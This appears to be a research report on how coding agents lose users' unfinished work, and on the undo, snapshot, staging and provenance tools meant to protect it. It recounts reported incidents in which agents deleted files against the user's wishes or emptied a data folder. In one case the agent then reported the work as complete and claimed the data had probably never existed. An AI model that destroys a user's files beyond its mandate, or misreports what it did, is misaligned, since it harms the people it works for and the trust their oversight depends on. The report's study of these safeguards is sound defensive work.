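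Even OpenAI's own models are hard to compare over time. GPT-5.5 scores 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions in its own card and 0.88 in the next one. OpenAI warns that such values can vary because it may have used a different version of the older model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), on an August update for ChatGPT, lists no test of data destruction in its contents. That gap matters little, since the update left the models in Codex unchanged. But between February and September, the main published measure changed from avoiding destructive actions to avoiding them and completing the task, and then to the rate of destructive actions in office software. Repeating one test over time would be more informative than publishing several better tests once each.

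Outsiders also can't check the results, because OpenAI hasn't published the tasks behind the destructive-action scores or said how many there were. If there were 100, the difference between 0.86 and 0.90 would be four tasks and could easily be luck, which would be very unlikely with 10,000.

The simulated users are a more basic problem for protecting unfinished thoughts. They make an edit, and the test checks whether it is still there at the end of the session. They don't come back a month later looking for a paragraph they cut, or leave two contradictory lines in a file because they haven't made up their minds. The tests mostly protect recent changes, so a model could learn to keep everything Mara typed today and still delete the two introductions she wrote last month. OpenAI could test for this fairly easily by adding old drafts and disabled code to its test folders, then giving the agent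 an unrelated task.

### When an agent should ask

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes an example almost identical to Mara's situation. A user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop, and the assistant misunderstands and deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). Under the Model Spec, the assistant should prevent such mistakes by considering which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and by asking clarifying questions where appropriate. The Model Spec treats errors in carrying out a correctly understood task as a separate risk, which the assistant can reduce through measures such as controlling side effects and staying within bounds.

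That distinction matches two of the explanations for Mara's tidy folder, misread scope and technical slips. It is useful because the two problems need different safeguards. Asking the user a question can reveal that the agent has the wrong files in mind, but it won't catch a wrong path in a command, which has to be checked separately.

The Model Spec doesn't require an agent to ask about every missing detail, though. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. This works well for reversible steps. If Mara's agent is unsure whether she wants her headings in bold, it can choose, and she can change them back. But if it doesn't know whether she still needs the only copy of a notebook, it would have to guess, so controlling its effects means not deleting the notebook.

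In practice, OpenAI's instructions have often discouraged questions. In its prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tells the model to stop and ask about unexpected changes, but also tells it twice to have a "bias to action" and not to end its turn with a request for clarification unless it is truly blocked. An agent could reconcile these instructions by asking only about other people's work. But in Mara's case, all her files were there from the start, so the agent sees no unexpected changes, and it isn't blocked either.

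Tests may add to the pressure to guess. OpenAI advises developers who are evaluating the model to turn up its autonomy or tell it that nobody will answer, though it concedes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. The advice is reasonable for tests that have no user to answer questions, but a developer who uses the scores to improve a prompt will tend to favour agents that guess. OpenAI has also built a test in which avoiding the task by needlessly asking for confirmation counts as a fault.

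An agent that asks about everything can end up no safer than one that never asks, because users may approve its prompts without reading them. One user in the public reports approved deletions this way.

If Mara needs 30 seconds to answer a question and two hours to recreate a lost notebook, asking before deleting it is worthwhile whenever there is more than about a 0.4% chance that she wants to keep it. Few agents could be about 99.6% sure that she doesn't want a half-run experiment. Asking about a formatting change that she could undo in 30 seconds would never save her time.

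The calculation assumes that she reads the question. With 200 old drafts, a question about each would take her 100 minutes, and she would surely stop reading well before the end. A single question about all of them would be quick to answer but easy to approve without thinking. The agent could do better by asking one question about the few items that have no other copy, such as the notebook and the second model, and leaving everything else where it is until she replies.

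The ideal test would count both the harmful actions an agent takes without asking and the pointless questions it asks. OpenAI does something similar for Auto-review, a separate model that can block an agent's riskier commands. OpenAI measures how many forbidden actions Auto-review catches and how many of 5,000 requests from ordinary use it refuses. Auto-review does slightly worse when it is unclear whether the user authorised the action. Requests to clean up a folder are usually unclear in this way, so a reviewing model is likely to struggle with the same cases as the agent it checks.

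## Undo, snapshots and version control under test

Agents and the models that check them will sometimes misjudge a cleanup, so it matters whether the owner can get the work back. Git, a product's undo button and backups are the usual ways to recover it, but each misses some files, often including exploratory ones.

### What Git can bring back

How well Git protects a file depends on whether its owner has staged or committed it. The table assumes the plain form of each command: `git reset --hard` with no commit named, `git clean -f`, `git restore` with the file's name, and `git stash`.

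| Kind of file | What Git holds | `reset --hard` | `clean` | `restore` | `stash` | What the owner can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, unchanged | The whole file | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Everything |
| Added to the index | The version the owner added | Discards it | No effect | Keeps it, discards later edits | Saves it | Usually the added version, for a few weeks |
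| Changed, not added | Only the older version | Discards the changes | No effect | Discards the changes | Saves the changes | The changes, but only after a stash |
| Never tracked | Nothing | Usually no effect | Deletes it | No effect | No effect without `-u` | Nothing, unless `-u` saved it |
| Ignored | Nothing | Usually no effect | No effect without `-x` | No effect | No effect without `-a` | Nothing, unless `-a` saved it |

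Ignored files are those that the owner has told Git to leave out, often because they are large, private or easy to regenerate.

In the second row, Git stores a copy of the file's contents when Mara adds it to the index. If a reset then discards the file, the copy stays in Git's storage without a name, and `git fsck --lost-found` can usually find it. By default, Git keeps such copies for at least two weeks, but an agent tidying the repository could run `git gc --prune=now`, which deletes them immediately. Commits are safer, because `git reflog` normally lists a commit for about 30 days after a reset removes it from its branch.

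Only Mara's two drafts are in the top row. Her second model and her doubt about rain are in the third, and the notebook is in the fourth. An agent could clean the folder by running `git reset --hard` and then `git clean -fd`, but this would destroy the second model, the doubt about rain and the notebook. Running `git stash -u` instead would leave the folder looking exactly the same, and Mara could bring everything back with `git stash pop`.

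Two Cursor users reported losing uncommitted work, but only one could probably recover it. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during a session, and Cursor's staff replied that `git stash pop` should recover them. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, the user had told an agent not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on them, permanently deleting several new bibliography entries. The sandbox didn't prevent this because an agent needs to be able to change project files to do its work.

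Exploratory work tends to be in the lower rows. About half of the people in Kery and colleagues' survey didn't use version control for it, and those who do may tell Git to ignore their data. *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* (2026) is a user's report of losing an ignored folder in July 2026. The folder held an application's chat logs, private keys and user-created characters. A Cursor agent had written a test that used this folder instead of a temporary one, and the test program emptied the folder before it started. The only command shown was one to run tests, so a reviewer looking for deletions would probably have approved it. Git had no copy of the folder and didn't list the loss as a change.

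Committing before each session is good advice, but it protects only the files included in the commit. In a reply to *Revert changes not actually reverting*, Cursor's staff suggest `git commit -am "checkpoint"`. The `-a` option includes only files that Git already tracks, so Mara's notebook would still be unprotected. Running `git add -A` first would include the notebook, though not ignored files.

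### Whether to tidy the history

Frequent commits would move most of Mara's work to the top row, but they also produce a messy history. Some programmers tidy that history before sharing it, and an agent might do the same if asked to clean up the commits.

Squashing combines several commits into one. Rebasing moves a series of commits to a new starting point. As *Rebasing*, another chapter of Git's official handbook, explains, Git finds the last commit shared by two lines of work, works out what each later commit on one line changed, and reapplies those changes in order on top of the other line. A merge instead joins the two lines and records both. The final files are the same either way, but a rebase makes the work appear to have happened in a single sequence.

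Suppose Mara commits her second model on Tuesday, tries to fix it on Wednesday and removes it on Friday. A plain rebase keeps all three steps as new commits. If she squashes them, the resulting commit contains no trace of the model, because it wasn't there before Tuesday or after Friday. Squashing is therefore the greater threat to her record of what went wrong.

The handbook describes two views of what a project's history is for. One is that it is a historical document, and changing it amounts to lying about what happened. The other is that it is the story of how people made the project, which they should edit for readers as they would a book before publishing it. The handbook acknowledges that people may need a record of their dead ends while they are working. As a compromise, it recommends rebasing freely on your own computer but never rebasing anything you have shared.

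Fossil, a rival version-control system, has no rebase command. Its designer, Richard Hipp, sought comments on a draft essay against rebasing in a post on the project's forum, *Rebase considered harmful* (Hipp, 2019). The published version, *Rebase Considered Harmful*, argues that a rebase is just a merge that leaves out where the work came from. It recommends improving the display if the full history is hard to read. Fossil lets people hide abandoned branches from the usual view and correct comments by adding new records, while the originals remain available.

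The essay also argues that squashing makes a project's history less useful. A developer who wants to know why a line of code exists can learn more from a ten-line commit with its own comment than from a 500-line commit that introduces a whole feature. Small commits also help with bisecting, a way of searching the history for the change that introduced a bug. In a squashed history, bisecting can only trace the bug to the whole feature, and someone has to work out by hand which step caused it.

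For work in progress, Fossil's argument is stronger. The handbook's compromise saves colleagues from having to untangle two versions of the same commits, but it lets people rewrite the commits that may exist on only one computer. Mara could avoid most of this risk by running `git branch before-cleanup` before anyone squashes the commits, which would keep the originals under that name.

There is still a reasonable case for tidying when other people have to read the result. A permanent record might also discourage people from saving rough work, and even a history that nobody can rewrite contains only what people save to it. Hipp admits in his essay that it is humbling to display his mistakes permanently on the internet, and that he often holds code back himself.

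### What the products save

Many coding agents save snapshots automatically, so users don't have to remember to commit. In the table below, the Cursor row is based on Tech Dev Notes' *pages/agent/overview.txt* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation. The other rows are based on the Claude Code documentation, Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, GitHub's page on Copilot CLI, Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, Hermes Agent's *Checkpoints and /rollback* and the Cline documentation.

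| Product | When it takes a snapshot | What it saves | Changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Before significant changes by the agent | All modified files | Not mentioned |
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Files that its editing tools change | Mostly not covered |
| Gemini CLI | When the user approves a file-editing tool (off by default) | The whole project | Not mentioned |
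| Copilot CLI | At each user prompt | The workspace | Covered |
| Kiro | At each user prompt | Files that its editing tools change | Not covered |
| Hermes Agent | Before file edits and certain destructive commands (off by default) | The project, except files over 10 MB | Covered for those commands |
| Cline | After every file edit or command | Project files | Covered |

The last column matters especially for tidying, which is largely deleting and moving files. In a comparison of agents' built-in tools, Zhong and colleagues list a file-deletion tool for Cursor but none for Claude Code or Gemini CLI, so those two normally have to delete files with a shell command such as `rm`.

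If Mara's agent were Claude Code, it would probably change her script and notes with its editing tools and delete the notebook with `rm`. Rewinding would restore the second model and the doubt about rain, but not the notebook, which Git doesn't have either. Claude Code's developer documentation indicates that a rewind can also reverse a shell command's changes to a file if the agent had already changed that file with an editing tool in the main conversation. Rewinding usually doesn't reverse edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job.

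With Gemini CLI, Mara would need to have switched on its snapshot feature beforehand. If the agent then edited the script first, the snapshot of the whole project should include the notebook, and she could restore the notebook after a later `rm`. If the agent deleted the notebook first, there might be no snapshot that contains it.

Size limits can also exclude files from snapshots. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a feature that leaves out new files larger than 2 MiB, and a notebook with a few saved charts can easily exceed that.

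An undo feature that covers more changes can also destroy more of the user's own work. Rewinding in Copilot CLI returns the whole workspace to its earlier state, including files the user has edited by hand, and deletes any file created since the snapshot. The user can't reverse the rewind. If Mara started a file of new ideas while the agent was tidying, and then undid the tidying, she would lose the ideas. Restoring a Kiro snapshot can also wipe out later manual edits to the same file.

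Hermes Agent handles this better. It stores a fingerprint of each file it writes, and a restore skips files whose contents have changed since then. It also takes a new snapshot before restoring, so the user can reverse the restore. Its weak point is the list of commands that trigger a snapshot, which includes `rm`, `mv` and `git clean`. A Python script can delete files without using any command on the list.

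### When the undo button doesn't work

Sometimes a product fails to do even what its documentation describes. *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, by _Z11, describes a refactoring task in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The agent ran a Python command that opened each file for writing before reading it. Opening a file this way empties it, so about 54 files lost their contents. The undo button had no visible effect and gave no error message. The user restored the files from Git but lost the uncommitted work.

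The person who replied on Google's forum couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt, the version and any logs, so the cause of the failed undo remains unknown. To a user, undo would appear to fail in much the same way if the change came from a shell command that the snapshots didn't cover. Claude Code can at least display "No files were restored" when its snapshots have expired.

In a reply to *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, Cursor's staff confirm a bug in which the chat looks reverted but the files stay modified. They also acknowledge, in *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, that undo can delete a whole file instead of reversing the changes to it. *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* reports that a rollback left the subagents' changes in place. Thread titles on Cursor's forum show that people were still complaining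 about undo in September 2026.

None of this shows how often undo fails, but an owner can test undo in a few minutes. They can create two junk files, have the agent edit one and delete the other with a shell command, then see what undo restores.

### YoloFS

Product snapshots miss changes largely because the harness has no direct record of what a shell command does. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built after studying the 290 public reports, moves the protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that programs use to read and write files. A deletion passes through the filesystem whether the agent uses `rm`, a Python script or a test that empties a folder.

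It works by staging. The agent appears to be changing the real files, but YoloFS keeps its changes separate. For each path that the agent has changed, YoloFS records one of three things:

- **New contents:** these are in a separate store, and the original file stays as it was.
- **Another location on the real disk:** this covers files that the agent has moved but not edited, so YoloFS needn't copy them.
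- **Nothing:** the file looks deleted to the agent, though it is still on the disk.

In Mara's case, the notebook would be marked as absent, the shortened notes would be in the store, and the two tables would appear in `data` and remain in `together`. Her real folder wouldn't have changed.

YoloFS also adds a line to a journal file for each change, noting what was at that path before. When the agent finishes, the user runs a review command that replays the journal and lists the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can then commit the changes, abort the session or leave everything staged for later. A commit in YoloFS applies the changes to the real disk and isn't a Git commit. The agent can't commit or abort its own changes.

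The review compares the agent's version with Mara's actual folder, not with Monday's commit, so it would show the deleted notebook and the removal of the second model, both of which Git would miss.

YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal, because staging alone would mix together the changes from many commands. It also gives the agent a list of what each command changed. If the agent edits a staged file again, YoloFS keeps the earlier version. The agent can return to any marker, which the researchers call travelling. Travelling preserves the abandoned steps, so the agent can go back to them if travelling was a mistake, and the user can inspect them.

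Undo can't help if an agent has read a password, so YoloFS also controls access. The user can set a rule for a file or folder, from full access to none, and change it while the agent is working. For example, Mara could make `notes.md` read-only. The agent could still read her questions about rain but couldn't shorten them, whatever command it tried.

#### Hidden damage

To test the snapshots, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command also did something destructive. In one, a script for removing build leftovers also deleted the README and the backup files. In another, a tool for checking code deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source code wasn't available. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers gave it no extra instruction to look for damage.

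Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11. After running the code checker, for example, it found two files missing, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and returned to the previous snapshot.

In the other three tasks, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, which the agent noticed but considered normal. The other two commands overwrote settings files. The agent took the new contents for ordinary installation values in one case and for corrections in the other. All of these changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

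Mara's situation is closer to those three. In the test, the agent didn't expect the damage, whereas her agent would delete the notebook on purpose. A message that `night.ipynb` was gone would only confirm that its command had worked. Self-correction therefore protects well against technical slips but poorly against misreading the scope of a task, or against a preference for clean final states if models have one.

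That leaves her own review, which the researchers didn't test with people. They counted a case as correctable if the changes were still waiting for a decision. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. Someone reviewing a reorganised folder of 200 drafts could easily miss one deletion.

#### Routine tasks

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file, to test whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, a difference of about one task.

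With YoloFS, the user answered an average of 0.4 permission requests per task, compared with 0.9 for plain Claude Code. For tasks inside the project folder, the average fell from 0.8 to zero. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 and succeeded in every task, but it allows changes inside the project without staging them.

These figures don't include the final review. YoloFS replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which probably saves time overall, but only if the user does the review properly.

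YoloFS slows file operations only slightly. Reading and writing a large staged file stayed within about 2% of normal speed, and committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. It currently runs only on Linux, so many of the people who lost files in the public reports couldn't have used it.

### Separate copies and backups

A simpler form of staging is to give the agent its own copy of the project. Git can create a worktree, a second working folder attached to the same repository. Hermes Agent's documentation recommends a separate worktree for each session, with snapshots as an extra layer, but cites no test of how much this helps.

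A new worktree contains only committed files. Mara's notebook and uncommitted notes would stay in the original folder, away from the agent, so the agent couldn't tidy them. Worktrees therefore suit tasks such as refactoring committed code much better than sorting rough notes. To have her notes sorted, she would need to copy the whole folder, let the agent work on the copy and bring back the changes she liked.

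Neither kind of copy protects the original if the agent can still reach it, as it reportedly did through links in the case of the 48,000 files. Worktrees also share one repository, and as Zhong and colleagues point out, Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Pushing commits to a remote server protects against that, as long as the agent can't delete or overwrite them there.

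Backups outside the agent's reach have worked better, at least in individual cases. Baude recovered lecture notes from Dropbox. The user who lost the application's data folder recovered only one character, which had its own repository on GitHub and a backup of its memory files outside the project.

That user also tried Windows's shadow copies, which are automatic snapshots of a disk. The earliest was taken at 23:39, five hours after the deletion, and contained only the nearly empty folder that the test had left behind. A daily backup would have been little use for notes written that afternoon. Synchronising services act faster, but they also copy deletions to every device, so the owner's protection comes from the old versions the services keep.

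### Losses that nobody notices

All of these methods require someone to notice that something is missing, usually within a limited time. By default, Hermes Agent keeps up to 20 snapshots per project for 7 days. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent prompts in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the last one. YoloFS protects the original only until the user commits. If Mara takes two months to notice that her note about the dry weeks is gone, she probably won't be able to recover it with any of the three.

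Longer storage would solve only part of this. By then the folder would hold two months of new work, which she would lose if she returned the whole project to its old state. She would have to restore one passage from one file, so she would need to know which file it was in and roughly when it disappeared. Git can search old commits for a phrase, but she isn't sure she ever wrote the objection down. A record of who changed what would narrow the search, but she would still need a reason to start looking.

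An agent can also make a loss harder to notice. When the Cursor agent that had wiped the data folder found source files missing, it rebuilt them and reported the work as complete. The test program had created a new, plausible-looking data folder, so later tests ran normally. The user noticed one damaged character within an hour but didn't realise until the next day that nearly everything else was gone. When asked where the data was, the agent said it had probably never been there. This account relies on a second agent's reading of the session records, but the time of the deletion matches a settings file left on the disk.

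Good undo might make people less careful. Cline's documentation says users can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". That is fairly sensible advice when a mistake visibly breaks a program, but it is bad advice for notes, where reading the changes may be the only chance to spot the mistake. No one seems to have tested whether people check less when they have an undo button. An easy test would be to plant a deletion in an agent's changes and tell only half of the participants that they can undo.

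Automatic warnings could catch some of the larger losses. _Z11 asked for Antigravity to stop when many files suddenly shrink, which would probably have limited the damage to the 54 files. This rule would not protect Mara's notes, because losing one sentence barely changes a file's size, and a file an agent was asked to condense is supposed to shrink.

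## Tools and rules that keep originals, alternatives and origins

If an assistant saved its tidy version in a new place and left the old files alone, Mara would have nothing to undo. Researchers have built several tools on this principle, and others that record where each part of a text or program came from. Most are prototypes that people tried for an hour or two, so the studies can show whether people can use them and like them, but not whether they prevent losses discovered months later.

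### A clean copy next to the messy original

*Managing Messes in Computational Notebooks* (Head, Hohman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Jupyter extension that makes a clean notebook from a messy one. The user clicks on the results they want to keep, such as a chart or a table, and the tool copies only the code that produces them into a second notebook, leaving the original unchanged.

To find that code, the tool logs every cell the analyst runs, in the order of running. When the analyst asks for a clean notebook, it takes four steps:

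1. It discards everything in the log after the last cell whose result the analyst clicked.
2. It joins the code of the remaining cells into one program.
3. It works backwards from the chosen results and keeps only the code they depend on, a technique programmers call slicing.
4. It puts that code into a new notebook, in the order in which it ran.

The tool uses no AI model and works the same way whether or not the code looks finished. If the analyst has deleted a cell that a result depends on, the tool restores it from the log. In the researchers' demonstration, a 47-cell notebook became a 16-cell one.

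Twelve professional data analysts tried the tool in a two-hour session. Each cleaned one notebook by hand and another with the tool, then analysed a set of film data. Nearly all rated the clean copies "very useful", and nine made at least one during the film task. The study didn't measure whether their notebooks were better or they worked faster. The analysts worked with other people's data, so none risked losing anything.

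Before they saw the tool, some of the analysts usually cleaned a notebook by deleting cells, but most copied the cells they wanted into a new one. An agent that deletes cells in place therefore does something most of these analysts avoid. Copying also makes mistakes easier to reverse, because a cell that the agent wrongly judges useless is still in the original notebook.

The clean copy can't replace the original, though. Slicing keeps only code that contributes to a result, so it drops dead ends. If Mara's second model were a block of comments in a notebook, it wouldn't be in the copy. The tool's log also omits cells that stopped with an error, and it lasts for only one session. An assistant that made a copy like this and then deleted the "old" notebook would destroy the record of what went wrong.

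### Several versions in one place

Variolite, the prototype editor that Kery and colleagues built after their survey, keeps alternatives inside the working file. The programmer draws a box around any amount of code, from a single line to the whole file, and adds versions of it as tabs. The editor runs the version in the visible tab. Mara could keep both models of the delays and switch between them with a click, without commenting anything out.

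The full prototype also saves the file and every box each time the program runs. The programmer can run or copy an old version but not edit it, and any changes start a new branch. If they choose one version and remove the box, the other versions stay in the history.

Ten students tested the boxes and tabs before the researchers added the saved history, so the trial provides no evidence about that feature. Nine could create versions and switch between them. The tenth selected only the name of a function, so her box enclosed one line instead of the whole function. All ten said they would consider using the tool.

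Variolite, which predates coding agents, stores its versions in separate files and can lose track of them if another program edits the code. An agent's edits could cause this, and the agent might also treat the separate files as clutter.

*ABScribe* (Reza, Dushniku and colleagues, 2023) tries a similar idea for prose, using GPT-4. The writer selects a passage, and the editor adds new versions, whether from the writer or the model, to the same field without overwriting the old ones. Pointing at a version's button shows that version in the surrounding text. The editor also turns each instruction to the model into a button that the writer can use on other passages.

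Twelve writers used both the ABScribe editor and an ordinary editor with a chat assistant. Both tools ran on GPT-4. With each, the writers had 15 minutes to produce eight variations of three passages in an email or a social media post. They found the work less demanding with ABScribe ($d=1.20$) and rated its revision process more highly ($d=2.41$). $d$ is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

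The task suited ABScribe because it called for 24 variations of one email, more than most people need. Several of the questions were also about things only ABScribe was built to do, such as reusing an earlier instruction. The interviews are more useful for judging whether it helps with unfinished thinking. A published novelist said that with the ordinary editor "I would feel like I have to commit pretty early on". Kidd's interviewees avoided the same pressure by leaving papers on the desk.

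### Sources an assistant may only read

Both of those tools need a special editor. An assistant with access to ordinary files can follow a simpler arrangement, which Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *LLM Wiki*, set out for people who want a model to maintain their notes. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, divides the material into three layers:

- **Raw sources** are the articles, papers, data and other files that the owner collects. The model reads them but never changes them.
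- **The wiki** is a separate folder of linked pages that the model writes and maintains, including summaries and comparisons.
- **The schema** is a file of instructions that tells the model how to do this.

When the owner adds a source, the model writes a summary page and updates the related pages, perhaps 10 to 15 of them. It also adds an entry to a log that it may extend but not rewrite. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and check the updates.

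If Mara treats her whole project folder as the raw layer, her line about the dry weeks stays in `notes.md` even if the assistant's neat account of the delays omits them. The two tables also stay side by side in `together`, and a two-word reminder stays where she will see it. Neither the notebook tool nor ABScribe protects how files are arranged.

But the rule that the model never changes a source is only an instruction in the schema, and agents sometimes ignore instructions or lose them when their context is compacted. Mara would be safer if she also made the folder read-only for the assistant, through file permissions or a filesystem like YoloFS. She would still need to be able to edit the notes herself, because they are less settled than a downloaded article.

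Karpathy reports no test of the arrangement. A commenter on the note, lidorshimoni, asks how to keep nuance from disappearing as the model repeatedly rewrites its pages, and suggests making the model support its claims with quotations from the raw files. The worry is reasonable, because agents' own notes fared badly under repeated rewriting.

Another commenter, hmbseaotter, describes a version that sorts contradictions by severity. Mild ones stay in the wiki with a flag, but a "hard" one stops the import until the owner resolves it. Flagging is much better than silently picking a side. But Mara's two lines about rain might well count as hard, and she would have to settle the question before she could add anything else. A tool for notes like hers has to let contradictions stay unresolved.

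At least one product already uses this pattern. Nous Research, which makes Hermes Agent, provides a version with a `raw` folder that the agent reads but never modifies.

### Tracing a summary to its notes

Keeping the sources helps Mara only if she can tell which of them a page came from. W3C, the web standards organisation, has a general model for recording where things came from, called PROV. Its three basic parts are entities, activities and agents, and the documentation for prov, a software library for the model, quotes their definitions. An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file. An activity is a process that involves entities, such as editing a document. An agent is responsible for an activity or an entity, and can be a person or software.

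Say that Mara has three notes, `rain.md`, `dry_weeks.md` and `roadworks.md`, and asks her assistant to summarise them in a new file. A simple PROV record of this could contain eight statements:

```
used(summarising, rain.md)
used(summarising, dry_weeks.md)
used(summarising, roadworks.md)
wasGeneratedBy(summary.md, summarising)
wasDerivedFrom(summary.md, rain.md)
wasDerivedFrom(summary.md, roadworks.md)
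wasAssociatedWith(summarising, assistant)
wasAssociatedWith(summarising, Mara)
```

| What Mara wants to know | Whether she can find out from the record |
|---|---|
| Which notes did the assistant read? | Yes, from the `used` statements |
| Who was involved? | Yes, from the `wasAssociatedWith` statements |
| Did it read `dry_weeks.md` before or after her latest edit? | Only if each version of the note is a separate entity |
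| Which note does the second sentence come from? | Only if each sentence is a separate entity |
| What is missing from the summary? | No, but she knows which notes to compare it with |
| Why is it missing? | No, unless someone recorded a reason |
| What was in a note that she has since lost? | No, unless a copy survives |

The third row is easy to get wrong because a file keeps its name when its contents change. In an example from W3C's *PROV Primer*, correcting a document's spelling uses the original version and a list of corrections, so the record has to distinguish the original from the corrected version.

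These eight statements contain one hint of a missing thought. The assistant used `dry_weeks.md`, but the summary doesn't derive from it, so the assistant apparently read the note and took nothing from it. A tool that automatically listed every opened file as a source of the summary would hide this. Provenance is useful alongside the originals but is a poor substitute for them, because if the assistant deleted the three notes afterwards, Mara would have an accurate list of them but couldn't read them.

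### Requests and the words they changed

More detailed records can cover single words. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, a plug-in for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The writer puts requests in the text, for example `<@edit: shorten>` beside a paragraph. Double round brackets mark the only part the agent may edit, and double angle brackets mark words it must leave unchanged. Mara could put double angle brackets around her line about the dry weeks before asking for a shorter version of the notes.

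For each request, Reactant saves the document and lets the agent edit a copy. The agent must then submit a list of its changes, marking each as an addition, a deletion or a transformation of earlier wording. Reactant checks that these changes, together with the unchanged text, turn the old version into the new one. It then stores both versions, the list and the exact request.

This is useful for unfinished work because the agent can't leave a removal off the list, or the list wouldn't reproduce the new version. But it could describe the removal misleadingly. It might cut two contradictory lines down to "effect of rain unclear" and call that a transformation, and the check would pass. Xiao states that the check establishes only that the list matches the two versions, so it doesn't show whether the agent preserved the meaning.

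Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for four months, much longer than any of the earlier trials, on work they chose themselves. They found uses beyond inspecting changes, such as asking an agent questions about a document's history. With three users and no comparison group, we can't tell whether Reactant saved anyone's work.

### Which lines an AI wrote

Programmers have developed simpler formats for code. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed standard for recording which lines came from an AI. A record lists files and line ranges, and can mark each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model, link to the conversation that produced the code, and include a fingerprint of the lines so that a tool can identify them after they move.

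To find out where line 50 came from, a programmer uses Git to identify the commit that last changed it, then checks that commit's record for the range that contains the line.

This procedure starts from a line that still exists, so it is nearly useless for Mara. Under the specification, a deletion counts as a contribution, but records locate contributions by their line numbers in the saved version, and a deleted line has none. If an assistant replaced her second model with three lines, the record would show only who wrote those three lines. She might find the deletion by following the link to the conversation, if the record has one and it still works.

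Cursor also leaves open where to store the records and what should happen to them when a rebase replaces the commits they refer to. A separate tool, *agent-trace-cli*, updates its own line-by-line records after a rebase. A developer's note also titled *Agent Trace* (2026) criticizes the specification for not covering how anyone would use the records.

Adoption of the format seems to be in its early stages. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks placed it in "Assess", its category for technologies worth exploring, and reported early interest from teams. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, the specification lists Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and Google's Jules as partners in drafting it. The coding agent VT Code can produce the records. SourcePulse's *agent-trace* counted 730 GitHub stars about three months after the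 project began, but stars are bookmarks and don't show that anyone uses the format.

A rival, Git AI, lists 12 supported agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The agents report which lines they wrote, so Git AI doesn't have to guess from the style of the code. It stores these reports in Git notes, which are attached to commits without changing them, and links each AI-written line to its prompt. Here too, the number of supported agents doesn't show how many projects keep such records.

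### What laboratories have to keep

Regulated science has required stricter record-keeping for decades. In the United States, 21 CFR 11.10(e) applies to certain electronic records in fields such as drug development. According to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the system must automatically log when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. The rule also states that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The company must keep this log, called an audit trail, for at least as long as the record itself.

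A related rule for laboratory studies also requires the reason for a change and the name of the person responsible, according to FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*. A technician who corrects a weight from 8.1 to 1.8 grams records both figures, the date, a name and an explanation such as "digits swapped". Under this rule, an assistant could still write Mara a shorter `notes.md`, but it would have to keep the original text about the dry weeks readable and give a reason for cutting it.

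The rule has proved hard to apply. In 2003, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces it, issued guidance saying it would interpret the scope of these regulations narrowly. It also didn't intend to enforce several requirements, including the one on audit trails, while it re-examined them. Other rules still applied. The FDA Group's *Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems* quotes the guidance as saying that companies must still follow any rule against obscuring previous entries.

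Even so, Gabriel Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls 11.10(e) one of the most under-implemented requirements for such systems, although it has been in force since 1997. Many teams log who changed what and when, and assume this is enough. They overlook the requirement to keep the earlier entry readable, which is the part that would protect a draft.

A company's compliance costs depend on how many systems it has to test, secure and maintain for years, so a single price wouldn't mean much. For one person's notes, storage is a trivial part of the cost. If `notes.md` is 20 kilobytes and Mara keeps 50 full copies a day, a year of copies takes up about 365 megabytes.

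Explaining every change would take her much more time. The programmers in Yoon and Myers's logs returned code to an earlier state 10.3 times an hour. At 15 seconds per explanation, explaining those reversals alone would take more than two and a half minutes an hour. People who are exploring wouldn't put up with this for long, and many of their explanations would be "trying something".

The FDA also asks for less, saying that audit trails generally need to cover actions "important enough to memorialize in the electronic record itself". A sensible rule for notes would be to save every earlier state automatically but require a reason only when an assistant removes something the notes' owner wrote. The assistant can supply the reason, so the owner has no extra work, although the assistant may invent it.

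### Whether the clutter just moves

Some analysts who tried the notebook tool noticed that every clean copy added another notebook to their folder. The copies also repeated the same opening code, such as the lines that load the data. Head and colleagues describe this as clutter across notebooks instead of within one. Kery and colleagues worried that Variolite might likewise end up "moving the problem". Its tabs become unmanageable beyond three or four versions, so the programmer has to open a separate diagram to see the rest.

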